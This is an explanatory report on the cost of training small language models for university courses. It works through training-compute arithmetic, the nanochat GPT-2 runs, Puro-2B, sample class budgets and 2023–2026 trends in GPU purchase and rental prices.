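# Will training a basic language model become cheap enough for a university course? Cost trends and the record of earlier technologies

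## What would it mean for language-model training to reach course scale?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. Repeatedly choosing a token, adding it to the passage and running the program again produces sentences, answers to questions or computer code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models.

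The program's predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers that start out random and that training adjusts. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has about 1.5 billion of them. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a computer feeds the model passages from an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the token that comes next, and nudges every parameter in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. The loss measures the size of the error, and it is low when the model gave the correct token a high probability.

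A model fresh from pretraining continues text fluently but is a poor assistant, and may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training, which is further training on examples, preferences or rewards, trains it to answer. For small models, most of the computing still goes into pretraining, according to nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard*, a public record of attempts to train a GPT-2-like model as fast as possible. The cost of training a small model therefore depends mainly on pretraining.

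### From arithmetic to dollars

Training is arithmetic, and the unit is the FLOP: one operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the estimate that the field still uses:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six comes from two steps. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. The rule leaves out the arithmetic that relates each token to the earlier ones in the passage. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, also leaves it out because it typically comes to less than a tenth of the total.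 For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the rule counts only those parameters.

The estimate has also reached regulators, because the European Union uses training compute to help decide which models its AI rules cover. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an official example in which training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The rule gives the same figure when six is multiplied by the number of parameters and the number of tokens.

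Post-training with rewards takes more compute per token than pretraining, because the model has to write its practice answers before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) puts the compute at 8 FLOP per parameter per token, or 10 when a second copy of the model serves as a reference. However, post-training a small model usually uses far fewer tokens than pretraining it.

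People rent training hardware by the GPU-hour, or one graphics processor for one hour. No processor runs at its advertised top speed throughout a real training run, because it spends part of the time waiting for data, so the relevant measure is the useful work it completes.

dollars = training FLOP ÷ useful FLOP per GPU-hour × price per GPU-hour

This example uses invented round numbers. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens needs 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A GPU with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at half that speed, performs 1.8 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP per hour, so the run takes about 67 GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour it costs $200, and eight GPUs working together would finish it in a little over eight hours.

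*Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on the first formula from a real training run. The model, trained at Tsinghua University, has about 2 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. The paper reports 22,514 GPU-hours, with each GPU sustaining 238 trillion FLOP per second in the first phase and 192 trillion in the second. Multiplying GPU time by speed gives the same total to within a couple of percent.

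The price is much less certain than the arithmetic. Luo and colleagues arrive at $6,900 by charging themselves $0.31 per GPU-hour, which is the cost of their own hardware and electricity spread over five years, not a public rental rate. They say some private providers confirmed similar prices, but the card they used, the RTX 5090, is a consumer graphics card that is hard to rent openly. The H200, a data-centre processor, rented for $4.00 an hour in August 2026. It is far faster, but by their own comparison the same amount of computing costs about 2.7 times as much on it. The same model would therefore cost something like $19,000 if the rented processors were kept equally busy.

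### Why each improvement costs more

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that links a model's loss to the resources that went into it. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89: an 11% reduction. The next 11% needs ten times as much again. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute, if the trend lasted that long, and it can't last forever. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with a floor:

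loss = E + A ÷ parameters^α + B ÷ tokens^β

E stands for the unpredictability of text, which training cannot remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text, so increasing only the model's size or only the amount of text soon brings little further improvement.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to train a larger model. With ten times the compute, the model would be 5.5 times larger but train on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow equally. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier experiments' use of one training schedule for runs of every length, which understated how well short runs could do. To test their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion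 tokens. It beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same amount of compute.

Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the same ratio as the invented $200 run above. Commercial developers of small models go far past that ratio, and one good reason is that a small model is cheap to run however long its training took. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists Meta's Llama-3.2-1B at 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion tokens, or 9,000 tokens per parameter. That works out to 5.4 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, 450 times as much as the invented run. On the same imaginary processors, training would cost $90,000 instead of $200 for a model of the same size.

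So knowing that a model has a billion parameters isn't enough to tell how much it costs to train. A cost trend is meaningful only for a fixed capability, a level of performance that stays the same while the cost of reaching it changes.

### Three targets and three budgets

The easiest target considered here is GPT-2 grade, meaning text that is fluent but often wrong. The usual measure is the CORE score, an average over 22 language benchmarks, on which the original GPT-2 scores 0.2565. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate that matching this score cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026.

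The middle target is a good 2024 model of one to two billion parameters, such as Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B. It can answer simple questions, do some school mathematics and write short programs. From here on, "basic language model" means any model from GPT-2's level up to that of the good small models of 2024.

The price of training frontier models, the most capable that exist at a given date, keeps rising. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive training run to date at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. At these rates, the ratio of frontier training compute to what a university can buy on a constant budget more than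 triples each year, even though the university's money buys more.

Here, training is at course scale if it finishes within a term and costs up to about $100 per student, or a few thousand dollars for one run that the whole class shares. Stanford already teaches a course in which students build the parts of a language model themselves, patterned on courses where students write an operating system. In March 2026 the course website listed standard prices of $4.99 to $7.49 an hour for a B200, a recent data-centre processor. At those rates, $100 buys between 13 and 20 hours on one processor. A research laboratory can spend more, perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. Luo and colleagues put the cost of repeating the training of OLMoE-1B-7B, a small model with a fully published method, at $200,000, and consider such sums out of reach for many small groups.

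| Target | One student (about $100) | One class (a few thousand dollars) | One laboratory (tens of thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 grade | Yes, one run | Yes, dozens of runs | Yes, hundreds of runs |
| Good 2024 model of 1–2 billion parameters | No | Borderline: about $4,400 on the cheapest hardware, perhaps $12,000 on rented H200s | Yes, with few second chances |
| Frontier | No, short by a factor of millions | No, short by roughly 100,000 | No, short by roughly 10,000 |

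The borderline entry is from Luo and colleagues, who estimate that $4,400 is enough for their recipe to match Qwen2-1.5B's average score on 15 benchmarks. That figure covers a single final run that succeeds the first time, at $0.31 per GPU-hour. Applying their hardware comparison to the same run gives the $12,000 figure. Time is also a constraint. The run used 14,262 GPU-hours, which would take more than a year and a half on one card, so a class with only one card could not finish by the end of term even if it had the money. Luo and colleagues ran it for two weeks, first on 24 cards and then on 96.

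Someone who says that language-model training is now cheap and someone who says that it is ruinously expensive may both be right, because they are looking at different rows of the table.

### Cheap to build, cheap to use, interchangeable

Commoditisation means that a product becomes cheap, widely available and much the same from every supplier. People often say that this is happening to AI models. The term covers three changes that needn't happen together. A product can become cheap to build, so that many people could make one. It can become cheap to use, whoever made it. And it can become interchangeable, so that buyers choose the lowest price.

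Llama-3.2-3B is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters and run them, but Luo and colleagues estimate that training it cost more than $1.5 million. Open-recipe models also come with the data, code and settings needed to repeat the training, but doing so can still be expensive. For one such model, SmolLM3-3B, they put the cost at $719,000.

Using language models has become much cheaper. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score on six benchmarks fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that models which led the field in 2023 had become about 1,000 times cheaper to use. These declines did not require cheaper training, because a developer can spread the cost of one training run over many customers.

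Buyers don't seem to treat open and closed language models as interchangeable. Demirer and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Open models there cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured intelligence but handled under 30% of the tokens. Loyalty can't fully explain this, because the leading model usually kept its place for only a few months. On Microsoft's cloud service, though, most firms that used several models sent over 90% of their traffic to one.

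*State of AI* (2026), an industry study of the same marketplace, concludes that language models are "not yet a commodity". Its headline result is that, across models, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because better models tend to cost more and the comparison therefore mixes the effects of price and quality. Demirer and colleagues have a cleaner test, in which different companies sell access to the same model and their prices change from day to day. A company that cut its price by 10% gained a little over 10% in use, much less than one would expect for identical goods.

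Switching suppliers can become harder for practical reasons even as prices fall. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that each supplier has its own format for connecting a model to outside tools, and that the savings from reusing stored work can tie a customer to the supplier that stores it.

Only the first meaning, cheap to build, directly matters for a university course. A class could train a model as capable as GPT-2 every week without producing anything a business would buy.

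### Two kinds of evidence

Measured cost trends are the more direct evidence on whether the middle target will come to fit comfortably within a class budget. They show how the dollar cost of a fixed capability changes over time, and they separate the savings due to cheaper hardware from those due to better methods and data. But the records are short, and a trend that has held for a few years can stop.

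Earlier technologies provide a longer record. IBM's first FORTRAN compiler, a program that translates human-readable code into machine instructions, took 18 man-years in the 1950s, and within about fifteen years undergraduates were writing small compilers as coursework. Operating systems and programming tools also became cheap, in different ways. These cases can show how far costs may fall and what stays expensive afterwards, but the comparison with language models is limited because the compiler's cost was largely skilled labour, and a good textbook can save a student most of that. A textbook can also explain how to train a language model, but the student still has to pay for the GPU-hours.

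## What can a university course train today, and for how much?

Anyone with a gaming computer can now train a small language model from scratch for little more than the price of the electricity, though the result will probably fall short of GPT-2. Matching GPT-2 costs between $40 and $75 on a rented machine, and about $1,000 is enough to train a model much better than GPT-2. Matching the good small models of 2024 is harder. A Tsinghua team matched one for $4,400, but few classes could rent the hardware it used at that price.

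### One graphics card at home

In December 2026 the Serbian press reported on Lyra-326M, a small conversational model. Its developer goes by Luka on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and gives his age as 14. According to *14-godišnjak iz Srbije napravio svoj AI model na samo jednom GPU* (2026), Luka trained it on a single RTX 3060 Ti, a gaming card with 8 GB of memory. *Dečak iz Srbije u svojoj sobi napravio ono u šta IT giganti ulažu milijarde* (Momčilović, 2026) reports that the model has 326 million parameters and was trained on 6.4 billion tokens for about 180 hours. The run used 57 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which *Koštalo ga je oko 1.300 dinara! 14-godišnji dečak iz Srbije napravio čudo* (2026) prices at about 1,300 dinars, or 11 euros. Luka also published the code, with notes on what went wrong.

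These numbers are consistent with each other. Six times parameters times tokens gives 1.25 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the card must have sustained about 19 trillion FLOP per second, which is believable for that model. The electricity used implies a steady draw of 317 watts, about right for a whole gaming computer under load. Luka used almost exactly 20 tokens per parameter, the same ratio as Chinchilla. A rented data-centre processor at $3 an hour, running at half its peak speed, would do the same computation in seven hours for about $21. Training at home saves a student who already has the card about $10.

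A similar experiment gives some idea of how good such a model is. *nanochat d24 base champion* documents a 910-million-parameter model that its developer trained for about 465 hours on an RTX 4070, a newer gaming card with 12 GB of memory. The model reached roughly 59% of GPT-2's score on CORE, a set of 22 benchmarks, each rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. The developer trained it for another 133 hours but published the earlier version. Luka's card is slower and ran for less than half as long, so Lyra is probably further below GPT-2, although a better training recipe could have closed some of the gap.

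### GPT-2 for $73, then for $40

Most of the evidence on GPT-2 grade comes from nanochat, a compact teaching program by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders. It covers the whole process, from preparing the text to a chat window in which to talk to the finished model. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, compares two training runs:

2019: 32 chips × 168 hours × $8 per chip-hour = $43,008

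January 2026: 3.04 hours × $24 per hour for a machine with eight H100 processors = $73

The first run produced the original GPT-2, with a CORE score of 0.2565, on Google's TPU v3 chips. The second produced a 24-layer model that scored 0.2585. The first run cost 589 times as much as the second, which Karpathy rounds to 600. Averaged over seven years, the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Better chips, software, training methods and data all contributed.

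By February 2 the record had fallen to 2.91 hours, with a slightly larger model, according to nanochat's leaderboard. *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (2026), an AI-generated log of a hobbyist's training run in June, lists the record as 1.65 hours. At the same $24 an hour, a run of that length would cost about $40, about 1,100 times cheaper than in 2019.

The 2.5-fold figure is an average between two points seven years apart, so it doesn't show whether the decline is speeding up or slowing down. The 2019 cost was reconstructed from a Reddit thread and a model's documentation page, using the public price of the chips, and OpenAI may have paid less. OpenAI was also training the largest GPT-2 for the first time and couldn't have tuned it for CORE, which didn't exist yet, while the 2026 developers knew which score they had to beat and stopped just above it. All of this makes the fall look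 somewhat larger than it would in a fair comparison. Karpathy thinks the 600-fold figure is an underestimate because plenty of improvements remain to be found, and the drop to 1.65 hours supports him.

The leaderboard has rules to stop contestants from tuning for the threshold alone. An entry has to work for models of several sizes, and contestants are also asked to report the model's error on unseen text, because CORE scores are noisy. Time spent on evaluation doesn't count toward the training time. The most useful rule for a class may be that one script in the program always contains the current record. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, anyone who runs that script gets the state of the art.

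Times are much shorter in a separate contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, where a much smaller model only has to reach a set loss. In October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the model hints from short word sequences that the program looks up in stored text. At $24 an hour, 6.7 seconds costs less than five cents, but that is the cost of reaching the speedrun's target loss, not of matching the full GPT-2 on benchmarks.

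For $40 to $73, a student gets a model that writes grammatical English and completes many simple factual sentences correctly. Karpathy judged its knowledge "pretty decent" from the samples. CORE mostly tests reading comprehension, common sense and general knowledge, and none of its tasks require writing a working program. A model that only just matches GPT-2 on CORE will be of little use for coding or multi-step mathematics.

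### From $200 to $1,000

A model with more parameters isn't always more expensive to train, or better. *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes NanoColibri-Instruct, which a few volunteers trained for about $180–260. They rented one GPU at a time and took turns, each continuing from where the last had stopped. The model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, in this case 0.34 billion out of 2.7 billion. Counting only those active parameters, training on 5.4 billion tokens took 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, slightly less than Lyra, which has an eighth as many parameters. On five of seven tests, NanoColibri beat ordinary models trained on the same number of tokens. That is a good result for the design, but the model is still far behind others of 2.7 billion parameters that trained on trillions of tokens. Taking turns on one GPU would also be practical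 for a class that can't book eight at once.

The best result near $1,000 is from an individual working in the evenings. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes debugging the code on a consumer card and then renting eight B200s for the final run. After 35.9 hours, $820 and 57.3 billion tokens, the 3.8-billion-parameter model scored 0.338 on CORE. The finished model scored 0.384 after 43 hours and 65.3 billion tokens, and worked with passages of 2,048 tokens, twice the earlier length. The last $178 brought more than a third of the total gain over GPT-2. The longer passages probably helped, but the model also trained on 8 billion more tokens, and we can't tell from these two scores how much each change contributed.

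Vergnes lists an earlier 32-layer nanochat model that also cost about $1,000 and scored 0.310. The difference between 0.310 and 0.384 is large, given that GPT-2 scored 0.2565.

The $998 price may be hard to repeat. Vergnes used eight processors for 43 hours, which is 344 GPU-hours at about $2.90 each. Among the B200 prices on Stanford's course website in March 2026, the only one close to that was $3.05 at Nebius, for machines that the company may take back in the middle of a run. Ordinary prices started at $4.99. At ordinary prices, the same run would have cost between $1,700 and $2,600, which a class could still afford.

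Vergnes's model was trained on 17 tokens per parameter, so it is also undertrained by commercial standards. Its training took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, around 120 times as much as Lyra's. It is clearly better than GPT-2 on CORE, but that is no evidence that it can do school mathematics or write code.

### Puro-2B: $4,400 for a good 2024 model

Puro-2B's target includes mathematics and code. Luo and colleagues compared it with Qwen2-1.5B on 15 benchmarks that cover both, along with reasoning and knowledge.

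The team trained it in two phases. Phase 1 used 439 billion tokens, took 10.4 days on 24 RTX 5090 cards and cost $1,840. In phase 2, they trained several versions from that starting point. One continued for 480 billion tokens on 96 cards, which took 3.6 days and brought the total to $4,370. This version beat Qwen2-1.5B and is the source of the $4,400 figure. The best version continued for 960 billion tokens, for a total of $6,890. It came close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Alibaba released a few months after Qwen2. The best version also used a more elaborate recipe, so the extra $2,500 isn't the only reason it did better.

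The paper also offers a cost curve for laboratories with less money. To make it, Luo and colleagues continued training from Phase 1 with different amounts of text, scored each resulting model and fitted a curve to average score against total cost. A group with $3,000 could use it to estimate roughly what score to expect. The curve holds only for this recipe, and every point on it includes a first phase, so it is little help to a class with less than $1,840, the cost of Phase 1. The curve can also be used to estimate the cost of reaching a given score. To match the best version with the simpler recipe, a laboratory would have to spend 2.4 times as much, or about $16,500.

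All these dollar figures use the team's rate of $0.31 per GPU-hour, which the paper calls rental-equivalent. An eight-card server costs the team an estimated 12,000 yuan ($1,763) a month, and dividing that by eight cards and 720 hours gives $0.31. The rate is reasonable for a laboratory that already has the servers and keeps them busy day and night. A department starting from nothing would face a different sum, because $1,763 a month adds up to about $106,000 per server over the five years that the rate assumes. Phase 1 needed three servers and Phase 2 twelve.

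Renting the same card is difficult because of NVIDIA's licence terms. Among the publicly available cards in the comparison, the RTX PRO 6000 is the best value, at $1.89 an hour. Based on advertised speeds, the same computing costs about two and a half times as much on it, so the $4,400 run would cost about $11,000.

The laboratory also had help from Yanfu Investments, an investment firm, which provided GPUs that let the team expand from 24 cards to 96 for Phase 2. The $6,890 is therefore a calculated cost, and the paper makes clear that it isn't what the team spent. The extra cards mostly shortened the training time. At the speed of Phase 1, the original 24 cards would have finished the $4,400 version in about 22 days instead of 14, which still fits into a term. A single server with eight cards would have needed about 65 days. Stanford's spring course in 2026 lasted 65 days from the first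 lecture to the last, so a class there could just about have finished the run by starting it on the first day, before the material had been taught.

Another obstacle to copying Puro-2B exactly is that Luo and colleagues modified NVIDIA's standard software to let consumer cards exchange data directly, which it normally prevents. NVIDIA doesn't support such changes, and its licence kept the team from publishing some of the details. The recipe also works with the unmodified software, but the cards communicate more slowly.

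| Run | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware and time | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyra-326M | 0.33 billion | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1 RTX 3060 Ti, 180 hours | about €11 of electricity | Probably below GPT-2 |
| nanochat, January 2026 | 24 layers | roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ | 8 H100s, 3.04 hours | $73 | CORE 0.2585 |
| NanoColibri | 2.7 billion, 0.34 billion active | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 1 rented GPU at a time | $180–260 | Beats token-matched models on 5 of 7 tests |
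| Vergnes | 3.8 billion | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 8 B200s, 43 hours | $998 | CORE 0.384 |
| Puro-2B, cheaper version | 2 billion | 1.1 × 10²² | 24, then 96 RTX 5090s, 14 days | $4,370 | Beats Qwen2-1.5B |
| Puro-2B, best version | 2 billion | 1.7 × 10²² | 24, then 96 RTX 5090s, 17.6 days | $6,890 | Approaches Qwen2.5-1.5B |

The compute column gives estimates based on parameter and token counts, except for nanochat, where the estimate assumes the processors ran at half their peak speed. The cheaper Puro-2B took about seven times as much compute to train as Vergnes's model. It is hard to tell how much more capable it is, because one model's score is on CORE and the other's is an average over a different set of tests.

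### A narrower target

A class that wants a useful model could train it for one kind of task instead of general ability. In *SWE-PreTrain*, Chai (2026) trained small models from scratch using only records of the commands coding agents ran, the files they edited and the results. Chai tested the models on 91 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that measures how well models fix real bugs in published software. A model with 905 million parameters, not counting its vocabulary tables, solved 34 tasks, and one with 22.8 million, a fourteenth of Lyra's size, solved 3.

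Three out of 91 is a poor score, but it's surprising that a model this small solves any. GPT-2 would be hopeless at this work. However, the training text is a record of what existing coding agents did, so the small model benefits from abilities that somebody else paid to develop. Training also requires passages of up to 32,000 tokens, because an agent's work on a single fault takes many steps. At that length, the arithmetic that relates tokens to one another can make up most of the cost of training a very small model. The rule of six leaves this arithmetic out, so a cost estimate based on parameter count alone would be too low.

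### How Stanford teaches it

Stanford's language-model course, CS336, has five assignments. Students first write the parts of a language model, including the program that cuts text into tokens, and train a minimal model. Next they make the code faster and spread it over several GPUs. In the third assignment they fit a scaling law using the course's training service. In the fourth they filter raw web pages and remove duplicates to make training text. In the last they post-train a model to solve mathematics problems.

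None of this requires each student to pay for a large run. The more obvious burden is the work. The course staff warn that students will write at least ten times as much code as in other classes and will be given very little to start from. Students may ask ChatGPT about concepts or small programming details but may not have it solve the assignments. Running nanochat's record script takes an afternoon and requires almost no understanding, so it has less in common with taking the course than the phrase "training a language model" suggests.

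CS336 is good evidence that the material fits into one term, but because Modal, a cloud company, sponsors the computing, it is weaker evidence that a university without a sponsor could afford the course. People who follow the course from home have to find their own GPUs. In March 2026 Modal gave every user $30 of free computing a month, enough for nearly five hours on a B200 at $6.25 an hour. Together, another supplier, rented out B200s only in groups of eight or more. The staff advise everyone to debug their code on an ordinary processor and to rent a GPU only once it works.

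### A budget for sixty students

Suppose that each student in a class of 60 does one nanochat run at the record speed:

60 students × 1.65 hours × $24 per hour = $2,376

That is about $40 per student. One rented machine could complete the runs back to back in just over four days. GPU rents have risen since Karpathy's January run, so $24 an hour may be too low. In August, an H200, which has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, rented for $4.00 an hour. A machine with eight H200s would therefore cost $32 an hour, and the class would pay around $3,170.

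With only one run each, students couldn't experiment, which is presumably the point of the exercise. Small experiments are cheap. A 12-layer nanochat model trains in about five minutes on the same machine, so each attempt costs about $2 at Karpathy's price. Ten attempts per student would add $1,200 for the class and bring the total to $60 per student. Karpathy does much of his own testing on small models, though he warns that some improvements disappear at full size. Students could learn this from their own experiments, but not from running the record script alone.

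| Plan for 60 students | Total | Per student |
|---|---|---|
| One nanochat run each, at $24 an hour | $2,376 | $40 |
| One nanochat run each, at $32 an hour | $3,168 | $53 |
| One shared run like Vergnes's, at ordinary B200 prices | $1,700–2,600 | $29–43 |
| One shared Puro-2B run, cheaper version, at $0.31 per GPU-hour | $4,370 | $73 |
| The same Puro-2B run on publicly rented GPUs | $11,000–12,000 | $185–200 |

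The shared Puro-2B run would give the class by far the best model, one that can do some school mathematics and write short programs. It fits the course-scale budget of $100 per student if the class can use a laboratory's own RTX 5090s, but costs about twice that on rented hardware. Sixty people would also depend on a single run lasting two weeks or more. Most of them would have nothing to do during it except watch the training loss, and a serious mistake in the second week could use up everyone's money.

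For most classes, an individual nanochat run for each student plus one shared run on the scale of Vergnes's seems the better purchase. Together these runs cost between $4,100 and $5,000 at the lower nanochat price, or $68 to $83 per student. Each student trains their own GPT-2, and the class also gets a model that is clearly better than GPT-2.

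## Is hardware still making training cheaper?

Hardware is still making training cheaper for anyone who buys chips. A dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about two and a half times as much computing power as at the start of 2023. But most courses would rent chips, and rental prices rose in 2026. The H100, the chip used for nanochat's $73 run, costs more per hour to rent than it did a year ago, even though it is now four years old.

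### Speed, price and rent

People often confuse a chip's speed with the speed each dollar of its purchase price buys and the computing each dollar of rent buys. These three measures have grown at quite different rates.

The speed of AI chips at ordinary 16-bit arithmetic has grown by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, according to Epoch AI. A faster chip finishes a training run sooner, but it saves money only if its price has risen less than its speed, as has been the case. NVIDIA's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, after inflation, and Epoch AI estimates that it delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That is 37 times the performance per dollar, an average improvement of 49% a year over nine years.

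Sales figures since 2023 show the same rate. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the total computing power of all AI chips sold by what buyers paid. Computing power per dollar grew by 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling about every 1.7 years. Ordinary computer processors historically took 2.3 years to double their performance per dollar, according to an older Epoch AI review.

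The growth was only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. A university would probably have done worse than the average, because the figures use advertised speeds and value Google's and Amazon's own chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, a price no university could get. The figures also stop at the end of 2025, just before server prices jumped.

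The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes a history of GPU rental prices alongside its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. In the first half of 2023, a one-year contract for an H100 cost between $2.70 and $3.40 an hour. By October 2025 the range was $1.45 to $1.95. Taking the middle of each range, a dollar of rent bought 1.8 times as much time on the same chip, an improvement of about 26% a year. By April 2026 the range had risen to $2.10–2.70, which reversed most of that gain.

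| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Speed per chip, 16-bit arithmetic | 36% |
| Speed per dollar of purchase price, 2023–2025 | 49% |
| H100 time per dollar of rent, early 2023 to October 2025 | about 26% |
| H100 time per dollar of rent, early 2023 to April 2026 | about 8% |

Renting a newer chip doesn't help much either. In November 2026, Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reported a median advertised price of $3.92 an hour for an H100 and $7.99 for its Blackwell successor, the B200. The B200 is about 2.2 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, so a dollar of rent buys only 9% more computing on it. Buyers gained more, since the closely related GB200 offered 76% more computing per dollar of purchase price than the H100 at the end of 2025. The chips' owners are therefore getting most of the benefit of the new generation, rather than the customers who rent from them.

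### Calculating with fewer bits

Some of the improvement in speed comes from using shorter numbers. The H200 can do 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second. Its tensor cores, circuits built for multiplying large tables of numbers, do 490 trillion with a 19-bit format, 990 trillion with 16 bits and 1,979 trillion with 8 bits. The chip is about 30 times faster with 8-bit numbers on its tensor cores than with ordinary 32-bit operations. Roughly a factor of seven comes from the tensor cores, and a further factor of four comes from shortening the numbers from 19 bits to 8. Shorter numbers also use less memory and take less time to move.

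The 8-bit format that Luo and colleagues used for Puro-2B has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits, so between 1 and 2 it can represent only multiples of 0.125. A model can still learn with such coarse numbers because each number that a layer produces is a sum of many products, and the rounding errors that push the sum up largely cancel those that push it down.

The errors don't cancel everywhere. Each training step changes a parameter only slightly, and in this format 1 plus 0.01 rounds back to 1, so the parameter would never change. Luo and colleagues therefore kept the permanent copy of the parameters in longer formats, made temporary 8-bit copies for the large multiplications, and left the most sensitive calculations at 16 or 32 bits.

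Outliers are another difficulty. Before rounding, the computer rescales the numbers to fit the range of the 8-bit format. If a whole table shares one scale, a few huge values can use up that range and leave the ordinary values with too little precision. Luo and colleagues followed a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek and gave each small block its own scale, so an outlier reduces precision only within its own block. A block is 128 consecutive values for the data passing through the model, or a square of 128 by 128 for the parameters.

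Training with 8-bit numbers reduced quality only slightly. In comparisons at five model sizes, it raised the loss by 0.0031 to 0.0039, which about 2% more computing could offset. At 1.7 billion parameters, it ran 1.36 times as fast as 16-bit training, or 1.34 times after accounting for the lost quality, so an equally good model needs 25% fewer GPU-hours.

Halving the number of bits didn't double the speed because only 72% of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers. If that part ran twice as fast and the rest didn't change, training would run at most 1.56 times as fast. Converting numbers between formats and waiting for memory reduced the gain further.

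Training with 4-bit numbers is the obvious next step. The card that trained Puro-2B is in theory four times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, and other researchers are already working on 4-bit training methods. But this source of savings must run out fairly soon, because a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values and precision can't be cut much further.

### Gaming cards

Luo and colleagues chose the RTX 5090, a gaming card, mainly because it was cheap. It has less than a quarter of the H200's speed and memory, and NVIDIA deliberately limits it to half its real speed for the arithmetic that training needs. But at the team's own cost of $0.31 an hour, it delivered about 2.7 times as much computing per dollar as a rented H200. Export policy and cost also kept the team from getting Blackwell data-centre chips such as the GB200, so the RTX 5090 was the most practical hardware with support for 4-bit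 arithmetic.

The main disadvantage of gaming cards is that they lack NVLink, the fast connection between NVIDIA's data-centre chips, so a method that needs constant exchanges between cards would leave them idle while they exchanged data. Luo and colleagues gave each card a run of consecutive layers, rather than splitting individual layers across cards, and trained several copies of the whole model on different text. With 24 cards, this used about 73% of the available speed, which is high. With 96 cards, each card worked about 19% more slowly because the copies spent more of their time combining results.

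This approach works for a 2-billion-parameter model, which is small enough to split across a few 32 GB cards, but it would work less well for a much larger one.

Most of the RTX 5090's 2.7-fold price advantage disappears when the card is rented rather than owned. It is hard to rent, but Sarı lists some offers at a median of $0.72 an hour, with 35% of them marked as available. At that price the card gives about 36% more computing per dollar than an H200 at its November median of $4.61.

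The cheaper Puro-2B run would cost about $10,300 at $0.72 per card-hour. This assumes someone will rent out 96 cards with a fast network between them, which advertised offers for single cards don't guarantee. Only a laboratory that keeps its own cards busy for years gets the full advantage.

### Rents go up in 2026

Until late 2025, most people expected the H100 to keep getting cheaper as Blackwell chips arrived. Rents for Blackwell chips were falling too, with the B200 dropping from about $3.20 an hour in early 2025 to $2.80 later that year, according to TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

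Then the trend reversed. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the hourly price of one-year H100 contracts rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Chips for rent without a contract had sold out. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same price they had agreed two or three years earlier, even though the chips had been expected to lose value.

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mostly to demand. AI companies were renting more chips to serve their customers, and programs that work through long tasks on their own were using far more tokens than ordinary chats. Memory prices also contributed to the rise. Contract prices for two common types of memory were on course to reach four and five times their level a year earlier, and server manufacturers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some rental companies responded by delaying or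 cancelling new installations, which reduced the supply of chips for rent.

The fast memory built into the chips made up 63% of their component costs by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

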